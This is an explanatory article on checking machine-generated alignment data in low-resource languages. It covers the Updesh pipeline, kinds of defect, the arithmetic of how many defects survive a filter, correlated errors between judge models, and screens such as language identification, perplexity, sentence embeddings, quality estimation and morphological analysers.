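# Verifying generated alignment data in languages where generators and judges are weak

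## How generated data is normally checked, and why the checks fail together in weak languages

Alignment data is the set of examples developers use to train a language model to follow instructions, prefer better answers and refuse harmful requests. This training comes after a much larger first stage, in which the model learns to continue ordinary text from sources such as websites and books. An example can be an instruction with a good answer, or a preference pair, which is one prompt with two answers and a label for the better one. It can also be a dangerous request followed by a refusal or by a label that marks the request as unsafe.

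Writing such examples by hand is slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model, called the generator, write or translate them. A judge, which is also a language model and sometimes the same one, then scores, compares or rejects the generator's output. Developers train on the examples that pass.

Developers have the most reason to generate alignment data in low-resource languages, where hardly any exists. These languages have little digital text or labelled data, so most models handle them poorly. A generator that is weak in a language can write sentences that look fluent to anyone who doesn't speak it, and a judge that is weak in the same language can let them through. Often nobody on the development team can read the results either, so the team usually has to decide whether the dataset is fit to train on from a handful of automatic scores.

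### Which languages count as low-resource

The most common measure of a language's resources comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). The paper sorts almost 2,500 languages into six classes by how much labelled and unlabelled data they have. It measures labelled data by the number of datasets in the large catalogues of the Linguistic Data Consortium and the European Language Resources Association, and unlabelled data by the number of Wikipedia pages.

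| Class | What the language has | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually no text of either kind | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Wallisian | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Some unlabelled text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Fijian, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | A small set of labelled datasets | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | A strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Cebuano, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
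| 4 | Plenty of unlabelled text, less labelled data than class 5 | Russian, Vietnamese, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Plenty of both | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Nearly nine in ten languages are in class 0. The classes are useful as a rough guide, but a language's class depends heavily on which sources of datasets are counted. In *Some Languages are More Equal than Others*, Ranathunga and de Silva (2022) repeated the count with datasets from Hugging Face, a public repository, included. That addition alone moved 87 languages to another class, 84 of them upwards. Welsh moved from class 1 to class 3, and Azerbaijani from class 1 to class 4.

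Languages in the same class can also have very different levels of support. Gujarati and Gorontalo are both in class 1. Gujarati has 56 million native speakers, and when Ranathunga and de Silva collected their data in late 2021, Google Translate, Facebook and the leading multilingual models all covered it. Gorontalo has a million native speakers, and none of the three covered it. A developer who knew only the class would expect the same trouble with both. The counts also predate today's models, and a count of datasets is only indirect evidence of how well a particular model writes a particular language, so a low class is only a reason for suspicion.

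### Updesh, from generation to human review

The pipeline behind Updesh, a set of 9.5 million instruction examples built mostly at Microsoft, illustrates the usual checks. *The Role of Synthetic Data in Multilingual, Multi-Cultural AI Systems* (Chitale, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) describes the pipeline for 13 Indian languages: Assamese, Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Odia, Punjabi, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu. *UPDESH* (Chitale, Gumma and colleagues, 2026), the version that appeared at the ACL conference this July, also lists English.

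The dataset has two parts. For the reasoning part, the team had Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, translate existing English material such as brain teasers, multiple-choice questions, estimation problems and school mathematics. They thought translation would do little harm here because reasoning depends little on language or culture. Stories, dialogues and questions about Indian life would carry Western assumptions if translated from English, so the team based this generative part on Wikipedia pages in the target language. Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model from Alibaba, used those pages to write questions and answers, dialogues, summaries and creative pieces. To cover local culture, the team also sampled about 26,800 items from Wikipedia's categories on Indian festivals, cooking, crafts and religious practice as starting points for further questions.

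Each language received about 525,000 translated examples and 158,000 native ones, going by Chitale and colleagues' counts for each task, so roughly three quarters of the data is translated. This proportion matters because the translated and native examples went through different checks.

The team first ran both parts through the same automatic filter, because they had millions of examples, too many to read. IndicLID, a language-identification program, had to recognise the right language with a confidence of at least 0.75, and the word repetition ratio, which measures how much a text repeats itself, could not exceed 0.75.

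Averaged over the languages, the filter removed only 0.035% of the mathematics problems and about 1.5% of most kinds of native text, but it removed 17% of the translations from English in the generative part. Assamese had the highest losses among these translations because the generator kept writing Bengali, a similar language with the same script. In Urdu, one set of worked reasoning examples lost many items to endless repetition. Chitale and colleagues take the low removal rates elsewhere as a sign of high quality. They could be right, but the rates would be just as low if the data had many faults that neither rule checks for.

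The team next checked the translated part by back-translation, which means translating the text back into its source language and comparing the result with the original. They drew 4,096 random examples from each of the eight subsets in each language, about 426,000 in all, and had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct translate them back into English. They scored the match with chrF, which measures, from 0 to 100, how much the character sequences of two texts overlap.

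The paper's main text describes the scores as consistently high, but the full table in the appendix is more uneven. Scores range from 42.95 for Odia reading comprehension to 96.59 for Assamese reasoning problems that come with worked examples. Averaged over the eight subsets, Bengali scores 78 and Odia 58. The Odia scores lie between 43 and 62, except on reasoning problems with worked examples, where the score is 93.61. The generator is unlikely to have mastered Odia for that task alone. Untranslated stretches of English would produce such a score, for instance, but the cause can't be determined from the table alone. In three places, neighbouring languages also have scores in the same column that are identical to two decimals (Assamese and Bengali in mathematics; Odia and Punjabi, and Tamil and Telugu, in multiple choice), which looks like a copying error.

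The generative part had no English original to compare with, so the team used both human raters and a judge model. They sampled 2,000 examples of short and long outputs, 100 from each of four task groups in each of five languages: Assamese, Gujarati, Hindi, Malayalam and Punjabi. Fifteen native speakers, hired through an agency, rated them from 0 to 2 on qualities such as fluency, instruction following, consistency of a character in a dialogue, and toxicity. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the same examples. Updesh differs from much multilingual work in using native speakers. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed 33 papers and found that researchers in this area tend to rely on one judge model and trust it too much.

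### What the Updesh figures can support

The native speakers gave 27 zeros in 10,000 ratings, or 0.27%. This is the paper's best evidence that the data is good, and it deserves some weight because the raters were reading their own language, but it supports a narrower conclusion than such a low rate might seem to.

The 0.27% is a share of ratings, and each example received about five. If every zero fell on a different example, 27 of the 2,000 examples, or 1.35%, failed outright on something. The figure excludes scores of 1, which mark text that is partly at fault. Nobody reviewed the other eight languages, including Odia, which had the lowest back-translation scores, and Urdu, which had a repetition problem. All four groups of tasks came from the generative part of the dataset. For the translated three quarters, the evidence of quality consists of the filter and the back-translation scores.

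GPT-4o's ratings largely agreed with the human ratings on toxicity, but much less on fluency and on the consistency of a character. The agreement on toxicity doesn't show that GPT-4o is a reliable judge of safety, because Chitale and colleagues used harmless prompts and, as they point out, expected next to no toxic text. In one count of 500 samples, the native speakers flagged only one as problematic, so a judge that called every sample harmless would have agreed with them 99.8% of the time.

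According to the appendix, the native speakers almost always gave the top fluency score of 2, so where GPT-4o disagreed with them, it must mostly have scored lower. If the native speakers were right, GPT-4o was marking down good Assamese or Malayalam, and a developer who used it as a filter would throw away sound data. If the native speakers were too generous, some of GPT-4o's lower scores may have been justified. The speakers were 15 people working through a vendor, and they may have compared the text with worse machine output. Percentage agreement does not distinguish between these two situations. It also does not show how many real faults GPT-4o would find, because the native speakers found hardly any.

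### Kinds of defect

A defect is a fault that makes an example unfit for training. Seven kinds of defect recur in generated alignment data. The illustrations here are invented, except for the Assamese case.

- Wrong language: a request for Assamese produces Bengali.
- Invented or ungrammatical words: a verb carries an ending that no speaker uses, much like "she goed" in English.
- Changed meaning: "take the tablet before meals" becomes "take the tablet after meals".
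- False content: a well-written answer names Kolkata as the capital of Odisha.
- Unnatural phrasing: an assistant addresses somebody's grandmother with the pronoun for small children.
- Reversed preference: of two medical answers, the one with the dangerous dose carries the label "better".
- Wrong safety label: a request for a poison recipe counts as safe because the judge does not know the local word for the poison.

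The automatic checks in the Updesh pipeline cover this list very unevenly. Language identification is designed to catch text in the wrong language, and back-translation can reveal changes in meaning. Neither can detect a false statement that was already in the English original. Back-translation would also miss the misused pronoun for small children, because it would come back into English as "you". Updesh has no preference pairs or safety labels, so its checks were not designed for the last two kinds of error.

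A reversed preference or a wrong safety label is also more serious than stiff phrasing, because it trains the model directly towards the behaviour the data was meant to prevent, while stiff phrasing teaches the model to sound stiff.

### How many defects a filter leaves behind

A filter's benefit depends on three rates. The defect rate p is the share of generated examples that are defective. The catch rate c is the share of defective examples that the filter flags. The false-alarm rate f is the share of sound examples that the filter flags.

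Start with N examples. Of these, pN are defective, and the filter flags the share c of them, so p(1−c)N defective examples stay in. The other (1−p)N examples are sound. The filter wrongly flags the share f of those, and (1−p)(1−f)N stay in. The share of defects in the data that survives is the number of surviving defects divided by everything that survives, and N drops out:

defects left = p(1−c) / [p(1−c) + (1−p)(1−f)]

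Two hypothetical datasets of 10,000 examples each illustrate this, one in a language that the generator and the judge both handle well and one in a language that both handle badly.

| | Well-handled language | Badly handled language |
|---|---|---|
| Defect rate p | 5% | 30% |
| Catch rate c | 80% | 30% |
| False-alarm rate f | 10% | 10% |
| Defective examples at the start | 500 | 3,000 |
| Defective examples flagged | 400 | 900 |
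| Sound examples flagged | 950 | 700 |
| All examples flagged | 1,350 (13.5%) | 1,600 (16%) |
| Examples kept | 8,650 | 8,400 |
| Defective examples among those kept | 100 (1.2%) | 2,100 (25%) |

In practice, the developer doesn't know p, c or f and sees only the flag rate. One dataset has a defect in every 87 examples and the other has one in every four, but the flag rates in the two languages are 13.5% and 16%, so the two filters seem to be doing about the same job.

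The flag rate can even be the same as in the well-handled language. It equals pc + (1−p)f, where p is the share of examples that are defective, c is the share of defective examples the check catches, and f is the share of sound examples it wrongly flags. Many combinations of these three values produce the same flag rate. If f stays at 10% and p is 30%, a catch rate of just under 22% gives the well-handled language's flag rate of 13.5%, but 27% of the surviving examples are defective.

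Filtering multiplies the odds of a defect, meaning the ratio of defective examples to sound ones, by (1−c)/(1−f). For the well-handled language, this factor is 0.2/0.9, so the odds fall to about 22% of their original value. For the badly handled one, it is 0.7/0.9, so they fall only to about 78%. If c equals f, the odds don't change. If c is lower than f, they rise, because the filter removes a larger share of the sound examples than of the defective ones.

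The flag rate does put an upper limit on c, the share of defective examples that a filter catches. A filter can't remove more defective examples than it removes in total, so c can't exceed the flag rate divided by p, the share of all examples that are defective. In the translated part of Updesh, the two automatic rules removed about 0.44% of examples overall (an average weighted by subset size). If at least 5% of those translations were defective, the rules caught fewer than one defect in eleven. The 5% is an assumption, since Chitale and colleagues did not measure the translations' defect rate, but the example shows that a filter can have a low removal rate because it misses most defects.

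*IndicDBBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions to databases that includes translations into five Indian languages, gives some real figures to set against the invented ones in the badly handled case. Its translations were screened by a quality-estimation model, which predicts how good a translation is without a correct one to compare it with. Two native speakers then independently judged whether each flagged translation, and each of 200 unflagged ones per language, kept the original meaning. The flagged and unflagged translations were shuffled together, and a third native speaker settled disagreements. The estimated share of wrong translations ranged from 5.0% in Hindi to 12.7% in Marathi. In every language except Marathi, the model had flagged between 11% and 24% of the estimated errors, which is lower than the 30% in the invented case.

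In Telugu, 9.9% of translations were wrong. By the formula, even if the filter had the best catch rate in that range and raised no false alarms, about 7.7% of the translations it kept would still be wrong.

In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), native speakers labelled machine-written claims about statistical tables as good or bad. They accepted 87–91% of the claims in English, Chinese and Spanish, but 66% of those in Hindi. The Hindi sample had only 49 claims, and the researchers later decided that one recurring complaint, which accounted for 13% of the sample, was acceptable. Counting those claims as good would raise the Hindi rate to about 79%, still clearly below the other three languages. Hindi is also among the better-supported languages of India. Together with the 27 zeros of Updesh, these results suggest that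 the defect rate varies a great deal with the task, the generator and the strictness of the reviewers, so a developer cannot assume that the rate found in someone else's dataset applies to their own.

### Why the judge misses what the generator gets wrong

In the invented cases, p rose as c fell. The source of the errors gives us reason to expect this.

A language model writes by choosing likely words, and it learns which words are likely from its training text. Some of its errors are slips, where it happens to pick a word to which it assigns a low probability. The generators used for Updesh, for example, picked words with some randomness, as is usual, which can occasionally produce a slip. A judge has a fair chance of noticing a slip, even if the judge is the same model, because the word stands out.

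Other errors come from gaps in the training text. A model trained on a lot of Bengali and little Assamese may assign a high probability to a Bengali form in an Assamese sentence, and generate it with no sign that anything is wrong. A judge trained on a similar mix will also rate the form as likely and give the sentence a good score. The same problem occurs when a word has two meanings and both models have learned only one of them, or when local slang is missing from both models' training text.

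The catch rate is thus an average over two sorts of error. Write s for the share of the generator's defects that fall into gaps it shares with the judge. Then

c = s × (catch rate on shared gaps) + (1−s) × (catch rate on everything else)

Suppose, for illustration, that the judge catches 80% of ordinary slips and 10% of errors from shared gaps. If one defect in twenty comes from a shared gap, c is about 77%. If seven in ten do, c is 31%, even though the judge and its instructions are the same. The checks fail together because thin training data raises both the number of errors and the proportion that come from shared gaps.

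Using a judge from another company could help if its gaps are different, but the evidence on whether they are is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture did so more often, which supports using judges from different developers. But more accurate models also did so more often, so two excellent judges may be less independent than two mediocre ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten judges on datasets of preference pairs and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. Judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model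 judges with specialised decision models and found that the two kinds tended to make errors in the same places, though its data could not establish why.

A correlation of 0.21 between two judges' misses does little harm when both judges are strong. If each judge misses 30% of defects, both would miss 9% if their misses were independent and about 13% with the correlation, so about 50% more defects get through. If each judge misses 70%, about half of all defects pass both judges either way (49% without the correlation, 53% with it). In a weak language, a second weak judge is therefore a poor substitute for a good one, and agreement between two weak judges is poor evidence that an example is sound.

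None of these three studies was designed to measure the correlation in low-resource languages, where it could be higher or lower. Higher seems more likely, because every developer has to draw on much the same small pool of digital text, so their models should have similar gaps.

Some current pipelines use the same model as generator and judge. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), Gemma-4-31B-it translates English documents into 12 South Asian languages, scores its own translations, rewrites the low-scoring ones and scores them again. The pipeline keeps native-script translations that score at least 75. Its output is pre-training text, not alignment data, but the arrangement would work the same way for either. The researchers acknowledge that the model may favour its own work. They also tested it on translations with planted errors, such as changed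 names or numbers, missing information, reversed meaning and mixed languages.

Testing a judge with planted errors is sensible and far better than not testing it, but the test covers only errors that somebody thought of. A judge may detect every altered number and still approve wrong verb endings that it would have produced itself. Rewriting is also risky, because each round moves the text closer to what the judge scores highly, and nobody has established whether native speakers would like it too.

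Back-translation can also miss errors that the translator and back-translator share. If both models attach the same wrong meaning to an Odia word, the error cancels on the way back and the English looks correct. Updesh used Llama models for both steps. Chitale and colleagues argue that the scores are a lower bound because the smaller back-translator's errors reduce them. That holds as long as the two models' errors add up.

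A check is more useful when its knowledge of the language comes from a source other than the generator. Updesh provides a modest example. When Qwen3 wrote Bengali instead of Assamese, IndicLID, a small classifier built only to tell Indian languages apart, caught the error. IndicLID cannot assess an argument or detect a false statement, so it would be useless as a general judge, but it could distinguish the two languages, which the far larger generator repeatedly failed to do.

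## Screening out wrong-language, broken and mismatched text automatically

IndicLID is one of several automatic screens that developers can run over a whole dataset before anyone reads it. They usually run the fastest screens first, so that the slower ones have less text to process. The usual order is script and encoding, language identification, repetition and length, perplexity, embedding similarity, and finally quality estimation. The early screens take almost no time. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) timed GlotLID, a language identifier that covers more than 1,800 languages, at about five minutes for a million lines on an Apple M4 Pro chip.

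In *BhashaKritika*, Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025) describe a pipeline with most of these screens. They built it at Krutrim, an Indian AI company, to clean 540 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of generated text in ten Indian languages. The pipeline has separate modules for language identification, rule-based filtering, perplexity filtering and quality classification, each with its own thresholds, and a last step measures social bias. The text is for pre-training, not alignment, but the paper gives the thresholds and the share of text each filter flagged, which few others do.

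### Script and encoding

This screen needs only the text. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, groups characters by script, so a program can calculate the share of a text's letters that belong to the expected script. It can also count the placeholder symbols that appear when software decodes a file incorrectly. The threshold for the share of expected letters must allow for foreign names, units and computer code, and the developer can set it by measuring how much of these the good examples contain.

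In early tests for *Scaling Low-Resource MT via Synthetic Data Generation with LLMs*, de Gibert, Attieh and colleagues (2025) noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4o occasionally wrote in the wrong script, most often in Serbian, which has both a Cyrillic and a Latin alphabet. They then named the script in every prompt. The BhashaKritika rule is looser than a check for one script, because it rejects a text only if more than 15% of its words are in neither Latin nor Indian characters. An answer in English would pass, and so would one in Telugu that should have been in Gujarati.

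Assamese and Bengali share a script, but not every letter. The letter for "r" is ৰ in Assamese and র in Bengali, and Assamese has a separate letter, ৱ, for "w". A long answer that contains র many times but never contains ৰ is very probably Bengali, and a one-line program can find it. This rule would miss Bengali words spelled with Assamese letters and would wrongly flag Assamese typed on a Bengali keyboard.

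### Language identification

Most current language identifiers use fastText, a small, fast classifier. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each word and each short character sequence in the text, adds the vectors, and converts the sum into one score per language, with all scores adding up to 1. The developer keeps a text if the requested language has the highest score and that score is above a cutoff, such as 0.5 in the web corpus HPLT 3.0 or 0.75 in Updesh.

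Because the scores must add up to 1, an identifier assigns a language to every text, even computer code or garbled characters. Text that fits nowhere else then collects under certain languages, which Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) call the "trash bin" phenomenon in *OpenLID-v3*. In HPLT 3.0 it collected under Ligurian, a regional language of Italy. Their new version of the OpenLID identifier therefore has an extra label for text that is not language.

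An identifier's published accuracy can be a poor guide to its performance on a new dataset. Accuracy is usually reported as F1, which combines precision (the share of texts given a language's label that are in that language) and recall (the share of a language's texts that receive its label). GlotLID averages an F1 of 96.5 out of 100 over the languages it covers on FLORES+, a set of clean, professionally translated sentences. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues measured 68.6 on web text that native speakers had labelled line by line. The two tests cover different languages, so the kind of text may not explain the whole drop. Generated text is tidier than web text, and an identifier's accuracy on it probably lies between the two scores.

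Asking a large language model to identify the language is not a safe replacement. In the same study, GPT-5 scored 66.6 on African languages, compared with 90.6 for GlotLID, though the two were nearly level on 76 widely supported languages (91.8 and 93.5). GlotLID had some advantage because its training data probably overlaps with the test data, and newer language models may do better.

### Close relatives and mixed text

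The averages also hide confusion between closely related languages, which matters most here because a generator that fails in one language tends to switch to a larger related one. Fedorova and colleagues tested identifiers on Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, whose speakers can mostly understand each other. The earlier OpenLID covered Serbian only in Cyrillic, and half of the text labelled Bosnian in HPLT 3.0 was Serbian in Latin script.

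The table restates their results on Twitter users' posts for a developer who asked a generator for Bosnian and wants to reject everything else. As in the filter formula, the last column gives (1−c)/(1−f), the factor by which filtering multiplies the odds of a wrong-language text.

| Screen | Other languages caught | Real Bosnian wrongly flagged | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLID-v3 | 77% | 24% | 0.30 |
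| OpenLID-v2 | 20% | 10% | 0.88 |
| GlotLID | 58% | 52% | 0.88 |
| OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID must agree | 100% | 100% | nothing left |

Only 21 of the users wrote Bosnian, so the figures in the third column are rough. Still, GlotLID, the best identifier overall in the other study, hardly helps with this group of languages. Requiring two identifiers to agree gave the fewest false labels on the general benchmarks, but the two never agreed on these posts, so the combined screen would have discarded them all.

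Some errors came from names, because a Serbian article about Croatia contains Croatian names. Others came from shared vocabulary. A person can tell Serbian from Bosnian by spellings such as *mleko* and *mlijeko* ("milk"), but the identifiers often relied on the many words that the two languages share.

The same problem occurs when models answer Assamese prompts in Bengali, and newer models still do this. *AssameseLM-E2B* (2026) compares a small model adapted to Assamese with general models of similar size. One of them, Google's Gemma-4-E2B-it, produced some partly valid Assamese, but its output often drifted towards Bengali. It averaged 3.53 for linguistic accuracy, against 7.30 for the adapted model.

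An answer wholly in Bengali is easier to catch than one that mixes Bengali with Assamese. If seven sentences are in Assamese and three in Bengali, an identifier that gives the whole text one label may well choose Assamese with a high score. Splitting the text first helps, and de Gibert and colleagues ran their identifier on each segment separately. But short segments can cause other errors. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues report that GlotLID labelled an English line of football club names as Banjar, a language of Borneo, and an Uzbek line containing some Russian as Hausa. A reasonable compromise is to test overlapping groups of two or three sentences and send the text to a native speaker if any group fails.

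Test labels can also be wrong. In another listed mistake, the annotators labeled a headline about religious freedom as Uzbek, while GlotLID labeled it as Uyghur. The headline's spellings are Uyghur, so GlotLID was probably right.

### Repetition, length and perplexity

Generators sometimes write the same phrase again and again. A repetition screen measures what fraction of a text consists of word sequences that have already occurred in it. BhashaKritika sets the limit at 0.3 for six-word sequences. Its length rule accepts texts of 100 to 2,500 words.

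Such thresholds should not be applied to alignment data, where a minimum of 100 words would delete a good 15-word refusal. For translations, a more useful measure is the ratio of the translation's length to the original's, with limits taken from known good translations in that language. BhashaKritika also rejects any text containing a word from a list of obscene terms. In safety data, this rule would delete many of the harmful requests the model has to learn to refuse.

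Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of N words,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(word | the words before it) )

A perplexity of 640 means that the model's predictions of the next word were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 640 equally likely words. Manoj and colleagues used a simple model, trained on 14.5 million texts, that predicts each word from only the previous four. For each language, they scored a separate set of good texts and put the cutoff at the 80th percentile, so the filter flags a fifth of those texts by design. They raised the cutoff where inspection showed that the filter was rejecting too much good writing.

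The final cutoffs run from 520 for Punjabi and 640 for Hindi to 35,100 for Tamil and 84,400 for Malayalam, so one cutoff for all languages would be useless. The four highest are all for Dravidian languages, which build long words out of many suffixes. This makes each word rarer and harder to predict.

The table gives the share of generated text, in per cent, that five of the filters flagged.

| Language | Wrong language | Repetition | Length | High perplexity | Low quality (classifier) |
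|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 11.10 | 0.21 |
| Gujarati | 11.20 | 18.93 | 11.21 | 0.22 | 23.96 |
| Hindi | 14.83 | 0.02 | 1.30 | 3.86 | 0.62 |
| Malayalam | 2.28 | 8.81 | 70.00 | 0.49 | 45.40 |
| Marathi | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 2.21 | 0.51 |
| Punjabi | 8.23 | 6.73 | 8.12 | 0.69 | 21.04 |
| Tamil | 0.21 | 0.33 | 3.97 | 15.10 | 12.04 |
| Telugu | 4.18 | 2.08 | 3.91 | 1.45 | 25.22 |

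Some of the language errors are easy to explain. Hindi often came out as Marathi or Sanskrit, and a news article that mentioned the government of Telangana, a Telugu-speaking state, led a model to answer in Telugu when the prompt asked for Gujarati.

The perplexity column is harder to interpret. Gujarati, Malayalam and Punjabi had the most repetition and the fewest texts with high perplexity. This fits how the score works, since repeated phrases are easy to predict and can make broken text look fluent. Manoj and colleagues also noticed that English names made good text look bad in Tamil and Bengali. Some of the perplexity model's training text was itself generated, so the model may also treat the generators' common errors as normal usage. Perplexity also can't detect false statements that are well written.

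The last column comes from a fastText classifier that Manoj and colleagues trained on about 384,000 texts that Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash had labelled as high or low quality. They report an accuracy of 98.9%, but the test set had no high-quality examples in Kannada, Malayalam, Punjabi or Telugu, no low-quality ones in Gujarati, and no examples of either kind in Odia. A classifier that labelled every Malayalam text low quality would have scored 100% on the Malayalam part, so the test can't show whether this one is right to flag 45% of the generated Malayalam.

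A developer can also filter by the generator's own confidence, without training a separate model. In *Bemba Speech Translation*, Al Farouq, Wassie and Moslem (2025) translated English sentences into Bemba, a language of Zambia, and scored each output by how probable it was under the translation model. After looking at samples, they removed everything that scored below 0.77, where higher means more confident, which cut the data from 85,000 sentences to 20,000. The benefit for the model they then trained was unclear, because some evaluation scores rose slightly and others fell. A confidence filter can remove slips, but not errors that come from gaps in the generator's training text.

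### Embedding similarity

The screens so far look at one text at a time. To find translations that don't match their originals, developers often use a sentence encoder, a model that converts a sentence into a vector called an embedding. Its training pulls sentences with the same meaning together, whatever their language. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors u and v,

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

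which is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if they are unrelated. The developer rejects pairs below a cutoff. A widely used encoder is Google's LaBSE, and the method assumes that the encoder has learned both languages.

In *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok*, Nyalang and Debbarma (2026) used LaBSE to score translations into a language it had never been trained on. Kokborok has about 1.5 million speakers, mostly in Tripura in north-east India. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash translate 24,999 everyday English sentences for about seven dollars, then scored the similarity of every pair. The average was 0.287, far below what is normal for languages that LaBSE supports. A cutoff of 0.3 would have kept 44.6% of the pairs, 0.5 would have kept 20%, and 0.6 only 10%.

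They inspected pairs from across the score range and found the translations acceptable even at scores between 0.04 and 0.15, so they kept every pair. If nearly all the pairs were sound, a cutoff of 0.5 would discard about 80% of the good translations. It would have to remove at least the same share of the bad ones to avoid raising the proportion of bad translations in the dataset.

Nyalang and Debbarma don't report how many pairs they inspected, so their result is stronger evidence against the filter than for the translations. They could have settled whether the filter works with a simple control, by also scoring each English sentence paired with a random Kokborok sentence. If the wrong pairs score about as high as the right ones, the encoder can't tell them apart.

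An encoder that supports a language may not handle every way of writing it. *BanglAssist* (2025) shows an encoder that placed Bengali sentences next to their English equivalents but failed to do so when the Bengali was in Roman letters, as people often type it. The example uses only two sentences, but repeating the test on any encoder takes minutes.

Even in a language it handles, an encoder can miss small changes of meaning because its vector summarises the whole sentence. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) tested five encoders on 1,850 examples, each of which required ranking a correct Greek translation above a faulty one. The encoders were right on 93% to 100% of the examples with wrong dates and times, but were clearly weaker on tense and pronouns. Filtering is harder than this test because a filter has no correct version to compare with.

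### Quality estimation outside its training languages

Quality-estimation models score the same pair of texts. The most common one, CometKiwi, is built on XLM-R, a model pre-trained on text in about a hundred languages, and is trained to predict human ratings collected at the yearly WMT translation conference. Its scores run from 0 to 1. In the Greek test, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, it chose correctly in 94.5% of cases, more often than any encoder, but in only 72% of cases with a wrong date or time.

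The ratings used to train CometKiwi cover few languages. De Gibert and colleagues had GPT-4o translate European Parliament proceedings from English into Basque, Scottish Gaelic, Icelandic, Georgian, Macedonian, Somali and Ukrainian. None of the seven were in CometKiwi's rating data, though all were in XLM-R's training text. CometKiwi still put more than 85% of the sentences in each language into its top quality bins.

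Native speakers then rated 100 sentences in each of five languages from 0 to 100. In Macedonian and Ukrainian, they agreed with the high automatic scores, and more than 92% of their ratings were 80 or above. In Icelandic and Basque, about 40% of the sentences were good (60 or more), about 30% were acceptable (40 to 60), and about 30% were rated lower. In Georgian, about 40% were unacceptable. Georgian had only one rater, who may have been strict, but the gap is very wide. The team found no raters for Somali or Scottish Gaelic, which along with Georgian had the lowest automatic scores.

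CometKiwi was more useful for ranking sentences within a language. In Georgian, its ranking correlated with the rater's at 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement, so the sentences it scored lowest tended to be the bad ones. The correlation was 0.43 in Icelandic and Basque and about 0.2 in Macedonian and Ukrainian, where nearly all the sentences were good and there was little difference in quality to rank. Bicleaner-AI, a classifier that predicts whether two sentences are translations of each other, had a correlation of at most 0.39 in every language and gave low scores to translations that the speakers had rated very highly.

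*IndicQE-APE* (2026) found the same split in Indian languages. CometKiwi-XL, a larger version, ranked translations within a language best of the tested models (0.671). But its average scores per language correlated only weakly with the human averages (0.34), while a model that was worse at ranking reached 0.91. These two correlations are based on only six languages, but a developer who applies one CometKiwi cutoff to all six could still be stricter in some languages than in others without noticing.

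For the least-supported languages, even the ranking of sentences by score is in doubt. *SSA-COMET* (2025) reviews earlier work in which both learned metrics and prompted language models did poorly on African languages with little data. Even the scores from AfriCOMET, a metric made for African languages, disagreed with human judgments on Twi, spoken in Ghana. The low catch rates in *IndicDBBench* are another reason to use the score to decide which sentences a native speaker should read first, rather than to delete every sentence below a cutoff.

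### Dictionaries and morphological analysers

Language identifiers, perplexity models, sentence encoders and quality-estimation models all learn from text, so in a language with little text they have gaps, as the generator does. A dictionary or a set of grammar rules that a linguist wrote doesn't have those gaps, although it has others.

A spell checker that flags every word missing from its list works badly in languages where a verb can have hundreds of forms. A finite-state morphological analyser suits these languages better. It stores roots and endings as a network of permitted steps, and accepts a word only if some path through the network spells it. In Kokborok, for example, *-kha* marks the past and *-nai* the future, so an analyser would accept a known verb root with either ending and reject one with an ending that doesn't exist.

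These tools can therefore catch invented words, impossible endings, and words from a neighbouring language that aren't in the dictionary. They will miss a past tense used where the future is needed, and any false statement made of real words. They will also flag names, loanwords, slang and dialect.

Their accuracy limits how strictly a developer can apply them. According to Nyalang and Debbarma, the Kokborok analyser is about 80% accurate. If that meant it rejected one valid word in five, and the errors were independent, a correct ten-word sentence would have only an 11% chance of passing unflagged. It is better to compare the share of unrecognised words in a text with the usual share in good text, and to list the most frequent unrecognised words for a native speaker. If the generator uses a word 4,000 times and no dictionary contains it, the word is either a gap in the dictionary or a systematic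 error, and a speaker can tell which in seconds. There seem to be no published measurements of such a screen on generated alignment data, so a developer has to measure its catch rate directly.

### Testing each screen before using it

Each of these screens has failed in at least one case, and a small test in the target language would have exposed most of the failures described here. Such a test needs a few hundred sentences and a few hours of a native speaker's time.

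1. Collect about 200 good examples that a native speaker has written or approved. They should resemble the real data, with short answers, refusals, names and numbers. Bible verses and Wikipedia sentences are a poor choice because the tools have probably trained on them.
2. Collect about 50 bad examples of each kind that the screen should catch. For Assamese these could be Bengali answers, Assamese answers with a few Bengali sentences, looping text, translations paired with the wrong original, and translations with one changed number or a dropped "not". Include real errors that the speaker has found in the generator's output, because planted ones are often easier to catch.
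3. Use half of both sets to choose the threshold, separately for each language.
4. Run the screen on the other half. Record the false-alarm rate on the good examples and the catch rate for each kind of defect, without averaging the kinds together.
5. Calculate (1−c)/(1−f) for each kind, and don't rely on the screen for any defect where the result is close to 1 or higher.

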